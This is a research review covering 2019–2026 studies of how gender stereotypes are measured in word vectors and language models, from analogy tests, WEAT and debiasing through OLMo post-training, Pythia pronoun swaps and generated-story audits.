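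## 2019–2022: what the word-vector evidence could and could not show

Swap tests measure what a program does, but most of the earlier evidence of gender stereotypes came from the word vectors themselves. Several research groups checked how much of that evidence was reliable.

### Analogies that could not have a neutral answer

Because of the standard rule against returning a word from the question, a program given "man is to doctor as woman is to" can't answer "doctor", however neutral its vectors may be. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, removed this rule and repeated the famous examples with the Google News vectors. They tried both the standard method and the formula that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used to search for pairs:

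| Analogy | Standard method | Standard method without the rule | Pair formula, original settings | Pair formula, restrictions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor | midwife | gynecologist |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer | no answer | schoolteacher |

The standard method gives "nurse" and "homemaker" only because a rule blocks its first choice, which repeats a word from the question. This doesn't prove that the vectors are neutral. On a standard set of analogies with known answers, removing the rule cut accuracy from 74% to 21%, mostly because the program gave answers like "man is to king as woman is to king". The step from "man" to "woman" is usually too short to reach a new word. If the method can't get from "king" to "queen" without the rule,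 its answer of "doctor" is weak evidence that "doctor" is free of stereotypes.

Even "gynecologist" is hard to interpret. The ten best answers also include "obstetrician" and "midwife", so the program may be matching medical workers to their patients. Without the rule, it completes "man is to doctor as dog is to" with "veterinarian", which does not show that the vectors portray dogs as vets.

The criticism applies only partly to the pair search. That search can't return doctor–doctor either, because the difference between a word and itself is zero and the formula gives it a score of zero. But it doesn't have to pair "doctor" with anything. It ranks all possible pairs, and a stereotyped pair reaches the top 150 only if the difference between its words closely matches the difference between "he" and "she". The criticism therefore weakens the crowd workers' finding that about a fifth of those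 pairs were stereotypes less than it weakens the analogy in the paper's title.

The results of the pair search still depend on its settings. The original limit of 50,000 entries excluded both "gynecologist" and "computer programmer". For "man is to doctor as woman is to", the search returns "midwife" when the maximum distance between "doctor" and the answer is 1, "doctors" when it is 0.8, and "woman" when it is 1.2. There is no set of correct answers to use in choosing between these settings.

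Researchers can also choose which answers to publish. Nissim and colleagues describe a paper on racial bias in which the researchers accidentally entered their analogies the wrong way round, but still found apparent confirmation of the stereotype they were looking for by reading further down the list of answers. One answer published in a later version of that paper ranked about 7,000th when Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce it.

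### Word choice and word frequency

WEAT, the association test, avoids some of these problems because it uses fixed lists of words and a formula, but its result depends on which words are in the lists. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) compared "door" with "curtain". "Door" was the more male word when "masculine" and "feminine" represented gender, but the more female word when "man" and "woman" did. Both results had the maximum effect size of 2.

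The maximum is automatic when the test compares only two words. WEAT divides the difference between the words' scores, s₁ − s₂, by the standard deviation of the scores. For two numbers, the standard deviation is half the distance between them:

effect size = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) = 2 or −2

In one comparison of "dog" and "cat", the scores differed by only 0.001, but the effect size was still 2. Caliskan and colleagues' published gender tests are much less vulnerable to this problem. They use about eight words in each list, so an effect size near 2 is possible only if the two groups hardly overlap.

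Ethayarajh and colleagues also showed mathematically that WEAT can find bias in a neutral word if the male and female words in the test aren't equally common. Common words tend to have longer vectors, and cosine similarity divides by length. The researchers thought this rarely mattered for gender, since pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally frequent in most corpora. But the pronoun "he" appeared 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times in the English Wikipedia of April 2021, according to Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*.

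To isolate the effect of frequency, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words in Wikipedia into random order. Each word kept its frequency but no longer appeared near its usual neighbours, so "nurse" appeared near "she" only by chance. They made five shuffled versions, trained vectors on them and scored each word by its average similarity to eight female words minus its average similarity to eight male ones.

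The scores should have shown no pattern, but common words leaned male with both word2vec and GloVe, and the lean grew with frequency. Rare words leaned female with GloVe and slightly male with word2vec. The researchers suggest that vectors reflect a word's frequency as well as its meaning, so common words end up closer to male pronouns, which are more common than female ones.

WEAT compares two groups of words, so a shift that affects both groups equally cancels out. The distortion is most serious when one group is much more common than the other, or when a study interprets a single word's score as its gender bias. Valentini and colleagues prefer a measure that works directly from word counts:

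bias of x = log (P(x | female words nearby) / P(x | male words nearby))

In the shuffled text, this measure skewed slightly male but did not clearly depend on word frequency. It is noisy for rare words, and because it counts only direct neighbours, it misses associations that run through synonyms.

### A direct comparison with the training corpus

The early word-vector papers didn't measure whether training had made stereotypes stronger. Ethayarajh and colleagues did, using a property of word2vec. If its vectors captured the corpus perfectly, it would be possible to calculate a word's gender lean in the vectors from word counts alone. For the pair "he" and "she", the two quantities are:

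- lean in the vectors = w · (he − she) / |he − she|
- lean expected from the corpus = k × log (P(w | "he" nearby) / P(w | "she" nearby))

The factor k depends on the pair but not on the word w. A positive result means a male lean and a negative one a female lean. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained vectors on Wikipedia, averaged both quantities over ten gender pairs and compared their sizes:

| Words | Average lean in the corpus | Average lean in the vectors | Change |
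|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random words, presumed neutral | 0.125 | 0.119 | −0.006 |
| 68 stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 | +0.197 |
| 164 words gendered by definition | 0.231 | 0.522 | +0.291 |

For the random words, which represent most of the vocabulary, training produced no average change beyond what chance would explain. The average lean of the stereotyped words grew by nearly 80%. "Nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047 and "housekeeper" from −0.132 to −0.927. Words that are supposed to have a gender, like "queen", changed even more.

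Some stereotyped words didn't follow the pattern. "Doctor" leaned slightly female in the corpus by this measure, and the lean shrank in the vectors. "Architect" went from −0.063 (female) in the corpus to 0.162 (male) in the vectors. The researchers' calculation ignores direction, so it counts this as an increase, but a reversal isn't amplification in the strict sense.

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to indirect associations, such as the neighbours that "nurse" shares with other female-leaning words. Training compresses information about a huge number of word pairs into a few hundred numbers per word, and words with similar surroundings end up closer together than their direct pairings would justify.

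This is the best evidence that word vectors can amplify a skew, but it has two weaknesses. First, the value of k is based on estimates. An error there would enlarge or shrink the leans of all three groups, so it is unlikely to explain why only two grew. Second, and more seriously, the stereotyped words came from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found in the Google News vectors, so the sample may favour words whose gender lean tends to be exaggerated in word vectors. The result also applies only to the vectors, not to the output of programs that use them.

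### What remains after debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction from neutral words, after which "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether stereotypes remained. They also tested a version of GloVe that Zhao and colleagues had designed to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector, so that users could delete that number.

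For each set, the researchers took the 500 words that leaned most female before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most male. A program then sorted the debiased vectors into two clusters by similarity, without gender labels. If debiasing had fully removed the original lean, the clusters would have matched it about 50% of the time.

In a second test, a classifier was trained on 1,000 words to recognise whether each had originally leaned male or female, then tried on 4,000 others.

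| Test | Google News vectors, before | After | GloVe, standard | GloVe, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier recognises original lean | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Most of the pattern survived because debiasing changes a word's position relative to "he" and "she" but hardly changes its distance from other words. "Nurse" is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg therefore proposed measuring a word's bias by its neighbours. Among occupations in the Google News vectors, the correlation between a word's original gender bias and its number of male-leaning neighbours fell only from 0.747 to 0.606 after debiasing.

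"Lipstick on a Pig" (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) calls gendered analogies "party tricks" and treats programs that learn from biased past decisions as the greater concern. A résumé-screening program could learn to mark down résumés containing a word that women tend to use, then do the same for similar words, without ever seeing a name or a pronoun.

The clustering result is easy to overstate because the test used the most strongly gendered words, many of which a program could separate by topic alone. The female list included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the male list included "rookie" and "training camp". Whether it matters that words about sport still group together depends on what the vectors are for. But the experiment refutes the idea that a word is free of gender once it is equally close to "he" and "she".

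Ethayarajh and colleagues partly defend removing the gender direction. They proved that, under certain conditions, it has the same effect as training on a corpus in which neutral words are equally associated with both members of each chosen pair. The proof covers only those pairs, so a word debiased with "man" and "woman" may still be closer to "policeman" than to "policewoman", which may explain why the clusters survived.

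They also found a more practical fault in the original method's list of words to leave unchanged, which included "wolf cub" but not "godfather". Among strongly gendered analogies, the method preserved 80% of the stereotyped ones and only 16.5% of the appropriate ones, the opposite of what it was meant to do. When they chose the words differently, it preserved 36.7% of the stereotyped analogies and 94.9% of the appropriate ones.

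### Tracing a score to individual articles

None of these experiments identifies which texts a stereotype comes from. The obvious way to find out is to delete an article, train the vectors again and see how the score changes:

contribution of an article = score with the full corpus − score without the article

Measuring each article's effect on bias by removing it and retraining the vectors would take more than a million training runs. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) estimated each article's contribution from a single set of GloVe vectors. Their method calculates how much the vector for each word in the bias test would move if one article's word pairings were removed. They applied it to 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, using the WEAT comparison of science and arts words with male and female ones.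 The effect size was 1.14 before any articles were removed.

To check the estimates, the researchers removed groups of articles and retrained the vectors five times for each group. They used groups because scores vary between training runs, which would hide the effect of removing a single article. In all four combinations of corpus and test they tried, the estimates accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the actual results. Removing articles at random almost never made a significant difference.

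Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, 0.07% of the total, reversed the score. The same articles also affected vectors trained with a different method. Removing the top 10,000, less than 1% of the corpus, reduced the effect size in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11, and the vectors completed ordinary analogies as well as before.

Many of the articles are plausible sources of the stereotype. Articles that increased the score include an obituary of the astronomer Kaj Aage Strand and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. One of the articles that reduced it most is "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky". Some influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms, so a search for direct pairings would have missed them.

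Because the researchers changed the corpus and observed the result, this is stronger evidence of cause than the earlier correlations with labour statistics. But it also exposes a weakness in WEAT. Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. A few articles can change a rare word's vector substantially, and WEAT gives that word as much weight as a common one. Removing a handful of articles could therefore improve the score while leaving most of the stereotyped text in place. However, the change wasn't confined to WEAT, since removing the top 10,000 articles also shifted the science and arts words as expected along a gender direction.

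### Do the scores predict what a program does?

Developers who debias word vectors usually hope to make the programs that use them fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no study that had checked whether a lower WEAT score has this effect. They made many versions of the same vectors, some less biased than the original and some deliberately more biased, by removing selected sentences from the corpus or moving words in the finished vectors. They then built a program with each version and compared the vectors' WEAT score with the program's behaviour.

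The researchers used the WinoBias sentences about occupations to test one kind of program, which worked out whom a pronoun referred to. Another kind detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets, and they compared its accuracy on abuse aimed at different groups. They used word vectors from both word2vec and fastText, a method that builds a word's vector partly from the sequences of letters in it.

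No relationship held across the experiments. The clearest, a moderate positive correlation for the pronoun program with word2vec, disappeared with fastText. For Spanish, none of the overall correlations was positive. Even before any changes to the vectors, the two training methods gave opposite results on English hate speech. The program's precision (the share of its hate-speech labels that were correct) was 10 percentage points higher for tweets about men than for tweets about women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise developers to test the finished program for the specific harm they are worried about.

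Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, thought the comparison had been unfair because some of the WEAT lists were about mathematics, science and the arts, while WinoBias is about jobs such as physician and secretary. A set of vectors could contain one stereotype without the other. They repeated the experiment with 45 sets of vectors for each training method and took the WEAT words from the application tests.

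| Application test | Correlation with original WEAT lists | Correlation with matched lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns (WinoBias) | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, men and women | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

Matching the words changed the conclusion completely for pronouns but made little difference for hate speech, perhaps because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful. Katô and Miyao still warn against using WEAT in place of an application test. Even when the matched WEAT score was zero, the pronoun program scored about 10 points higher (out of 100) on sentences that fitted the stereotype than on sentences that contradicted it.

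Language models raise the same difficulty. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with bias in applications. The correlation vanished (r² = 0.025) when the measure and the application used different datasets. An internal score may therefore predict behaviour only if the researcher already knows which behaviour to look for and has suitable data, in which case they could usually test the behaviour directly.

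### Behavioural tests have to be checked too

A behavioural test can also be a poor measure. *Taking a Step Back* (van der Wal, 2026) applies psychometrics to this problem, the study of how to measure qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if those results reflect what it is supposed to measure. By these standards, the door–curtain reversal suggests poor reliability, because two reasonable versions of a test disagree. The shuffled Wikipedia experiment suggests poor validity, because part of the score reflects how common a word is.

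Tests of language models can fail in both ways. One popular test, CrowS-Pairs, measures whether a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a version that goes against the stereotype. Later researchers found mistakes in its sentences and unclear definitions of its stereotypes. Van der Wal also cites experiments in which scores changed with the wording of the instructions and copies of a model trained from different random starting points got inconsistent results. A difference between two models on such a test could therefore come from chance or wording.

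The result of a swap test can also depend on the statistic used. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a swap test of a program that ranks job applicants. The program would have passed with no concerns if judged by changes in applicants' scores, how many stayed in the top ten, or gaps in selection rates. Only measures of the ranking's stability and accuracy showed that some versions of the applications had fared differently.

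## 2023–2026: tracing gender associations from training text to language model output

To test whether a language model amplifies a gender skew in its training text, researchers need both that text and the model's output. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training text, so outside researchers usually compare the output with labour statistics or people's opinions instead. A few developers do publish theirs, and since 2023 researchers have used those developers' models to compare output directly with the training text.

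Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, had to rely on outside baselines. They gave four language models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun that could refer to either, such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late." The models were on average 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was female, and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was male. Only 5% of the models' responses mentioned that the sentence was ambiguous.

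*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) describes this result as amplification beyond the figures for the US workforce. The models may not have amplified their corpus, however, because the corpus itself may have been more skewed than the workforce, as the news mentions of managers were. Requiring the models to pick one person may also have exaggerated a slight preference.

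### Comparing OLMo with its training text

Thaler and colleagues studied OLMo 7B, an open model trained on 2.46 trillion tokens of Dolma. They had counted gendered words near 220 job titles in that corpus, so they could use it as the baseline.

They gave the base model 23 sentence openings for each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and generated 50 continuations of each under four settings for choosing words. A continuation counted as female if the only gendered words in it were female, and as male if they were all male. The researchers discarded the rest. For each occupation they then calculated:

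change = women's share in the output − women's share in the corpus

They repeated this with two later versions of the model. OLMo 7B SFT had also learned from example instructions and answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 7B Instruct had further training on pairs of answers, which taught it to favour the preferred one. The table gives the average change in percentage points:

| Occupations | Base model | SFT | Instruct |
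|---|---|---|---|
| All | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | −15.7 | +5.5 | +24.4 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |

Thaler and colleagues call a positive number amplification, but the formula measures women's share rather than the size of the skew. A fall in women's share amplifies the skew for the 192 of 220 occupations where male words outnumbered female ones, but reduces it for the other 28.

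Another of their measures, each occupation's distance from an even split in either direction, avoids this problem. The average distance was 25 percentage points in the corpus and 35 in the base model's output, which supports the conclusion that the base model amplified the skew overall. The distance was 21 points for SFT and 25 for Instruct, which was no closer to an even split than the corpus. Instruct had moved many occupations past the middle. In architecture and engineering, women's share, inferred from the figures, was about 19% in the corpus, 12% in the base model's output and 70% in Instruct's.

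The base model's excess probably doesn't come from always picking the most likely word. All four settings involved some randomness, and the setting and prompt type together explained only about 2% of the variation in women's share.

The measurements have other weaknesses. The corpus figures come from single sentences and the output figures from whole texts, which are more likely to mention both genders and so drop out of the count. First names didn't count as gendered words. The base model continued a sentence, while the later versions answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber," so the wording of the prompts could explain part of the jump between the base model and SFT.

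### When prompts differ from the training text

Comparing a model's output with its training corpus can also suggest amplification where there is little or none. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examined Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. The model at first seemed to exaggerate the link between gender and occupation in its training images considerably. But the captions of those images often stated the person's gender, and the researchers' prompts didn't. When the researchers accounted for such differences, the amplification shrank drastically.

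Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of engineers, 30 of them women. The captions of 20 of the women say "female engineer", and the other 80 captions say only "engineer". Ten of those 80 pictures show women, so a program that learned the captions perfectly would make 12.5% of its engineers women when asked for "an engineer". It would seem to have cut women's share by more than half from the collection's 30%, although it had matched their share in the pictures captioned "engineer". The difference comes from the same habit that leads writers to specify "male nurse" but not "female nurse".

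The most serious objection to the OLMo result is that the Dolma counts and the prompts aren't directly comparable. The counts include phrases such as "female engineer", because "female" and "woman" were on the list of gendered words, while the prompts named only the job. This mismatch could explain some of the base model's 8.5-point shortfall. A fairer baseline would use only passages that introduce a worker without stating a gender and reveal it later, for instance through a pronoun. Thaler and colleagues didn't separate those passages, so nobody knows how much of the gap would remain.

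Word counts may also miss much of what a model learns. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, Belém, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) used statistics from training data to find sentences in which no word was noticeably associated with either gender. Each sentence worked equally well with "he" or "she", so a model that had learned only word-by-word associations should have assigned the two versions about equal probability. The 28 models tested did so for only 9–41% of the sentences.

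AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024), a plain-language account of the study, reports that most of the models strongly favoured "he" in "The flight cancellation affected [pronoun]" but favoured "she" in a sentence about planning adventurous holidays every year. In two of the five sets of sentences, the models systematically favoured the male version.

More frequent use of "he" in a corpus might explain some of the male preferences, but not the female one. Combinations of words may matter even when each word is neutral by itself. If so, a gap between a model's output and simple counts from its corpus could reflect a pattern the counts missed rather than amplification.

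### Changing the text and training again

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the training text and observing how the model changes. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built a family of 16 language models for experiments like this. They trained all the models on public text in the same order and saved 154 copies of each during training. Anyone can take one of those copies, alter the text that came next and resume training.

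Biderman and colleagues changed most masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the last 7% of training in one experiment and the last 21% in another, or roughly 21 billion and 63 billion of about 300 billion tokens. Both changes reduced gender bias on a test chosen to measure it. Because the rest of the training stayed the same, this is direct evidence that pronouns in the text contribute to stereotyped behaviour and that changing them late in training still has an effect.

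The swap went in only one direction, unlike the balanced augmentation of earlier studies. Suppose a corpus uses "he" for most engineers and "she" for most nurses. After the swap, it uses "she" for most of both. The pronoun is then a weaker clue to the job, but the text has far more female pronouns than male ones. A test that measures only the link between pronouns and jobs would show an improvement but not the new imbalance.

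In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) swapped pronouns only in documents that mentioned the professions used in a test of which person a pronoun refers to, then retrained a model on that part of its training text. Bias fell, but the documents matched to the test didn't fully account for the bias. The rest could come from documents that never mention the profession, just as word vectors pick up associations from shared neighbouring words.

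#### Cheaper experiments on small models

A single training run for BERT takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor, according to Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. They instead used a small model of the same type that takes about 30 hours to train. It learns from 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old may have encountered. Male words made up 2.07% of this corpus and female words 1.03%.

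They trained this model from scratch on several altered versions of the corpus. To check that the content of each change mattered, they also made random changes of the same size:

| Change to the corpus | Bias score | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Add a gender-swapped copy of each sentence with a gendered word | Clearly lower | Slower to develop, then nearly normal |
| Duplicate the same number of random sentences | Slightly lower | Similar loss |
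| Delete toxic sentences | Much lower | Slightly worse |
| Delete the same number of non-toxic sentences | Smaller reduction | Similar loss |
| Have another model randomly change references to gender and race | Lower than with swapped copies | Slightly better |

The swapped copies lengthened the corpus by about 59%, so the second row is needed to rule out repetition as the cause of the improvement. Repeating the swapped training from four different random starting points gave consistent results. Deleting the toxic sentences worked better than having a larger language model rewrite them politely. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have introduced the larger model's own biases.

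The bias score averages two tests, one of them CrowS-Pairs, which other researchers had already criticised for its flawed sentences. Both tests cover other stereotypes as well as gender, so it isn't clear how much of each reduction was in gender bias. The small model can fill in missing words but can't write stories. It and BERT responded very similarly to several other debiasing methods, but the researchers still recommend confirming any promising method on larger models.

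These retraining experiments show that changing the training text changes the model's bias. They don't compare the strength of a skew in the text with its strength in the model, so they leave open whether ordinary training amplifies the skew.

### Following a model through post-training

The OLMo comparison suggested that post-training can reverse the overall shortage of women, but it covered only two later versions. Gadhia and colleagues followed a newer model, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, through four stages. They tested the base model and then the model after each of three kinds of post-training:

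- supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers
- direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers
- reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check

At each stage the model wrote short stories about people in 15 occupations. The prompt gave the person's job and whether they had been to university, and for half of the 19,200 stories it also gave their gender. The figures for how often the model wrote about a woman come only from the 9,600 stories where the prompt left gender open.

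A separate language model classified the gender of each main character from names, pronouns and descriptions. Among stories whose prompts had stated a gender, the classification matched the prompt in 90.5%, was the other gender in 5.5%, and was undetermined in 4.0%.

#### What an odds ratio of three means

After SFT, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times those in the base model. They were 2.77 times as high after DPO and 3.14 times as high after RLVR. Odds are the number of women divided by the number of men, so tripling the odds doesn't triple the number of women. If p is women's share in the base model and r is the odds ratio, the new share is:

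new share = r × p / (1 − p + r × p)

For three invented starting points, the reported ratios give:

| Women's share in the base model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 90% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

The rise from the base model to SFT is much better established than the later rises. The 95% confidence intervals for the three ratios (1.72–3.11, 1.65–4.65 and 2.14–4.62) overlap so much that the later stages may have added little.

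Occupation mattered far more than the stage of training. Compared with artists, the odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for secretaries and 7.40 times as high for nurses, but only 0.016 times as high for mechanics and 0.006 times as high for carpenters. If 75% of the artists were women, 96% of the secretaries and 2% of the carpenters would be women. A university education doubled the odds of a female character.

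The statistical model behind these ratios assumes that each stage multiplies the odds by the same amount in every occupation, so it can't test whether post-training narrowed the differences between occupations. Evidence on that comes from the separate results for each job, where male-dominated occupations remained the least likely to have female characters at every stage.

#### Looking for the cause in the fine-tuning data

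The developers of OLMo 3 published its fine-tuning data, so Gadhia and colleagues could check whether the example answers explained the increase. The data contain about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and answers, with 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones. This 7.7% female surplus is far too small to account for odds that more than doubled. Most of the 15 occupations also appeared mainly with men, which is the opposite direction from the increase.

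The counts don't rule out the data as a cause. The word lists included terms with other meanings, such as "miss" and "pop". More importantly, the researchers judged each worker's gender from the user's instruction, whereas fine-tuning teaches the model to write the answer. A few examples that resemble the test, such as requests for short stories, might also have more influence than their share of the data suggests. The count covered only the SFT examples, not the later training data.

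The prompts could also account for some of the rise. The base model received the opening of a story to continue, while the later versions received an instruction. This difference affects every comparison with the base model but not comparisons among the three later versions. The prompts also invited the model to fill in missing details, "for example: name, gender, ethnicity", which may have emphasized gender more than an ordinary request would.

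Even OLMo 3's base model chose women more often than US labour statistics would predict in nearly all of the 84 occupations from which Gadhia and colleagues drew their 15. The earlier OLMo base model had leaned towards men. Differences in training text or prompts might explain this. Gadhia and colleagues didn't measure the occupations' gender skew in OLMo 3's original training corpus, so their results can't show whether the base model reproduced, amplified or reduced it.

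Their sample also covers only one size of one model family, English prompts and two genders. They chose the 15 occupations partly by how the base model behaved in a preliminary test, which may have favoured jobs with unusually many female characters. Some occupations matched the labour statistics only loosely. "Entrepreneur", for example, stood in for a category of miscellaneous managers.

### More women, but in the same order of jobs

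A model can make women more common in its stories about every occupation without changing which occupations are the most female. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found this pattern in ten models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini, Gemma and Llama. For each of 106 occupations, they asked each model 75 times for the opening of a story about someone in that occupation, with the character's full name. They inferred the character's gender from the name, which was correct for 98.77% of the 3,000 stories they checked.

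Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, compared with five for men. Across all the occupations, men's share of the characters averaged 14 to 29 percentage points below their share in the labour statistics, depending on the model.

To compare the order of the occupations, Chen and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of occupations and checks whether two rankings agree about which is more male:

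tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the stories and human ratings of how male each job seemed averaged about 0.65, compared with 0.56 for the actual gender makeup of the workforce. Ignoring ties, this means the stories put about 82% of job pairs in the same order as the ratings and 78% in the same order as the workforce data. All ten models were closer to the ratings, but the difference is modest. Some of it may come from the labour statistics, which often put several occupations in one category and so can't rank them against each other. The ratings date from 2003, so the models matched an old set of stereotypes.

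An average can therefore improve while the stereotypes remain. In the table of invented starting points, women's average share across the three jobs rises from 50% to 66% after the final stage, yet the job that began as the most male is still the most male. Conversely, a model that made women 70% of the workers in every occupation would remove the link between gender and job while still favouring women overall.

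Chen and colleagues suspected that post-training had caused the general increase. As evidence, they reported that men were the main characters in 82% of stories written by GPT-2 XL, an older model without post-training. But the old and new models also differ in size and training text. The stages of OLMo 3 provide better evidence because each version started from the one before it.

### How the stories describe women and men

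The number of women in a model's stories also doesn't measure how the model portrays them. Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 for biographies and character descriptions in 63 occupations. Without any instruction about gender, all three models produced more women in most occupations than labour statistics would predict. Two of the models never produced a non-binary character, and the third produced none in 35 of the occupations.

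Mickel and colleagues then looked for words that were significantly more common for one gender within the same occupation. Across many jobs, descriptions of women had more words related to empathy, yoga, passion, advocacy and inspiration, while those of men had more words related to sport. These differences resembled those that appeared when the prompt stated a gender, more closely in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5. The researchers warn that adding more women to a model's output could spread these portrayals further.

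Gadhia and colleagues also found that, when prompts stated a gender, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than its stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. SFT increased the variety of stories about men by 0.99 standard deviations but that of stories about women by only 0.27, which left the stories about women about half a standard deviation less varied. A similar gap remained after the later stages.

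In the same stories, occupation and education had a larger effect than gender on how favourably the base model described someone. It described women slightly more favourably than men, by 0.20 standard deviations. Having been to university raised favourability by 0.54 standard deviations, and the gap between teachers and mechanics was more than two standard deviations.

#### Stories for daughters and sons

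A swap test can measure such differences more directly. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the story was for a daughter or a son. They varied the storyteller and the family's country of origin across pairs and analysed 62,873 stories.

Stories for sons had 8.5% more words related to agency (taking action and achieving goals) and 6.7% fewer related to communion (closeness to others). Words for assertiveness were 18.9% more common in sons' stories, and words for sociability were 14.4% less common. The balance shifted toward agency in sons' stories in all 15 models with enough stories to compare.

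These differences are consistent but small in any one story. Agency words rose from about 32 to 35 per thousand, or about half a word more in a 200-word story. A parent probably wouldn't notice this in one evening, but the effect could add up over many stories. The counts also include every character, so they don't identify who was brave or kind. Three reviewers compared 50 pairs of stories, and their judgments matched the word counts better for some qualities than for others.

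Like other swap tests, the daughter–son comparison shows unequal treatment but not amplification. It also does not show how a model would assess a woman's job application, which hiring audits test separately.

### Male characters in local-language media

Some language models can identify who usually does a job but still favour men when writing about it. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually does 12 jobs and 10 household tasks. They asked eight language models the same questions. They also asked the models, without mentioning gender, to write material such as scripts and podcasts about a person doing each job or task.

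When asked directly, the models gave answers that largely matched the survey. Averaged over five general-purpose models and all 22 roles, the answers implied that 44% of the people in these roles were men, compared with 66% in the generated media. The gap was largest for cooking, where the share of men was 16% in the direct answers and 79% in the generated media. The percentages for the direct answers are approximate, because the researchers had to convert phrases such as "most often done by men" into numbers.

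For the three countries outside the United States, English prompts produced only small shifts that chance could explain. The shift was four to six times larger with Hindi prompts for India and Yoruba prompts for Nigeria, and about twice as large with Swahili prompts for Kenya. Prompts in Hausa, also spoken in Nigeria, produced no shift. Grammar alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, because Hindi verbs often indicate a person's gender but Yoruba pronouns don't.

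The result seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding of many women in their stories. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of roles, the mention of a nationality, the language of the prompt and the method of identifying gender. The studies also use different baselines. Chen and colleagues compared women's share with the workforce, while the shift here is relative to the models' own direct answers. But the baselines can't explain why one study's stories had mostly women and the other's mostly men. A model may not consistently favour women or men, so a test in English with one kind of story can't establish how it behaves in other languages or kinds of story.

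Earlier studies of film and television found about three men for every woman, or 75% men. The models' 66% is close enough to suggest that they learned the pattern from media or from writing about it, but this is a guess, because Kazemi and colleagues didn't examine the training text.

When the researchers asked for balanced representation, seven of the eight models overshot and favoured women. For GPT-5.1, the correlation between its characters and the local survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22. Asking the models to match the country's population avoided the overshoot but didn't reliably improve the match with the survey.

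UlizaLlama3, which was adapted for Swahili, was the only model whose media had more women than its direct answers implied, although the evidence was borderline. Its fine-tuning conversations came mostly from pregnant women and new mothers. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model with the same underlying design, shifted towards men. The two models also differ in language and in how their developers adapted them, so the comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that fine-tuning text can change the default gender.

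## 2023–2026: what happens when model output reaches people and new training data

Some model-generated text and labels end up online, where developers collect them to train later models. Some also influence what people write and believe. In both cases, a small skew could grow through reuse, even if each step adds little.

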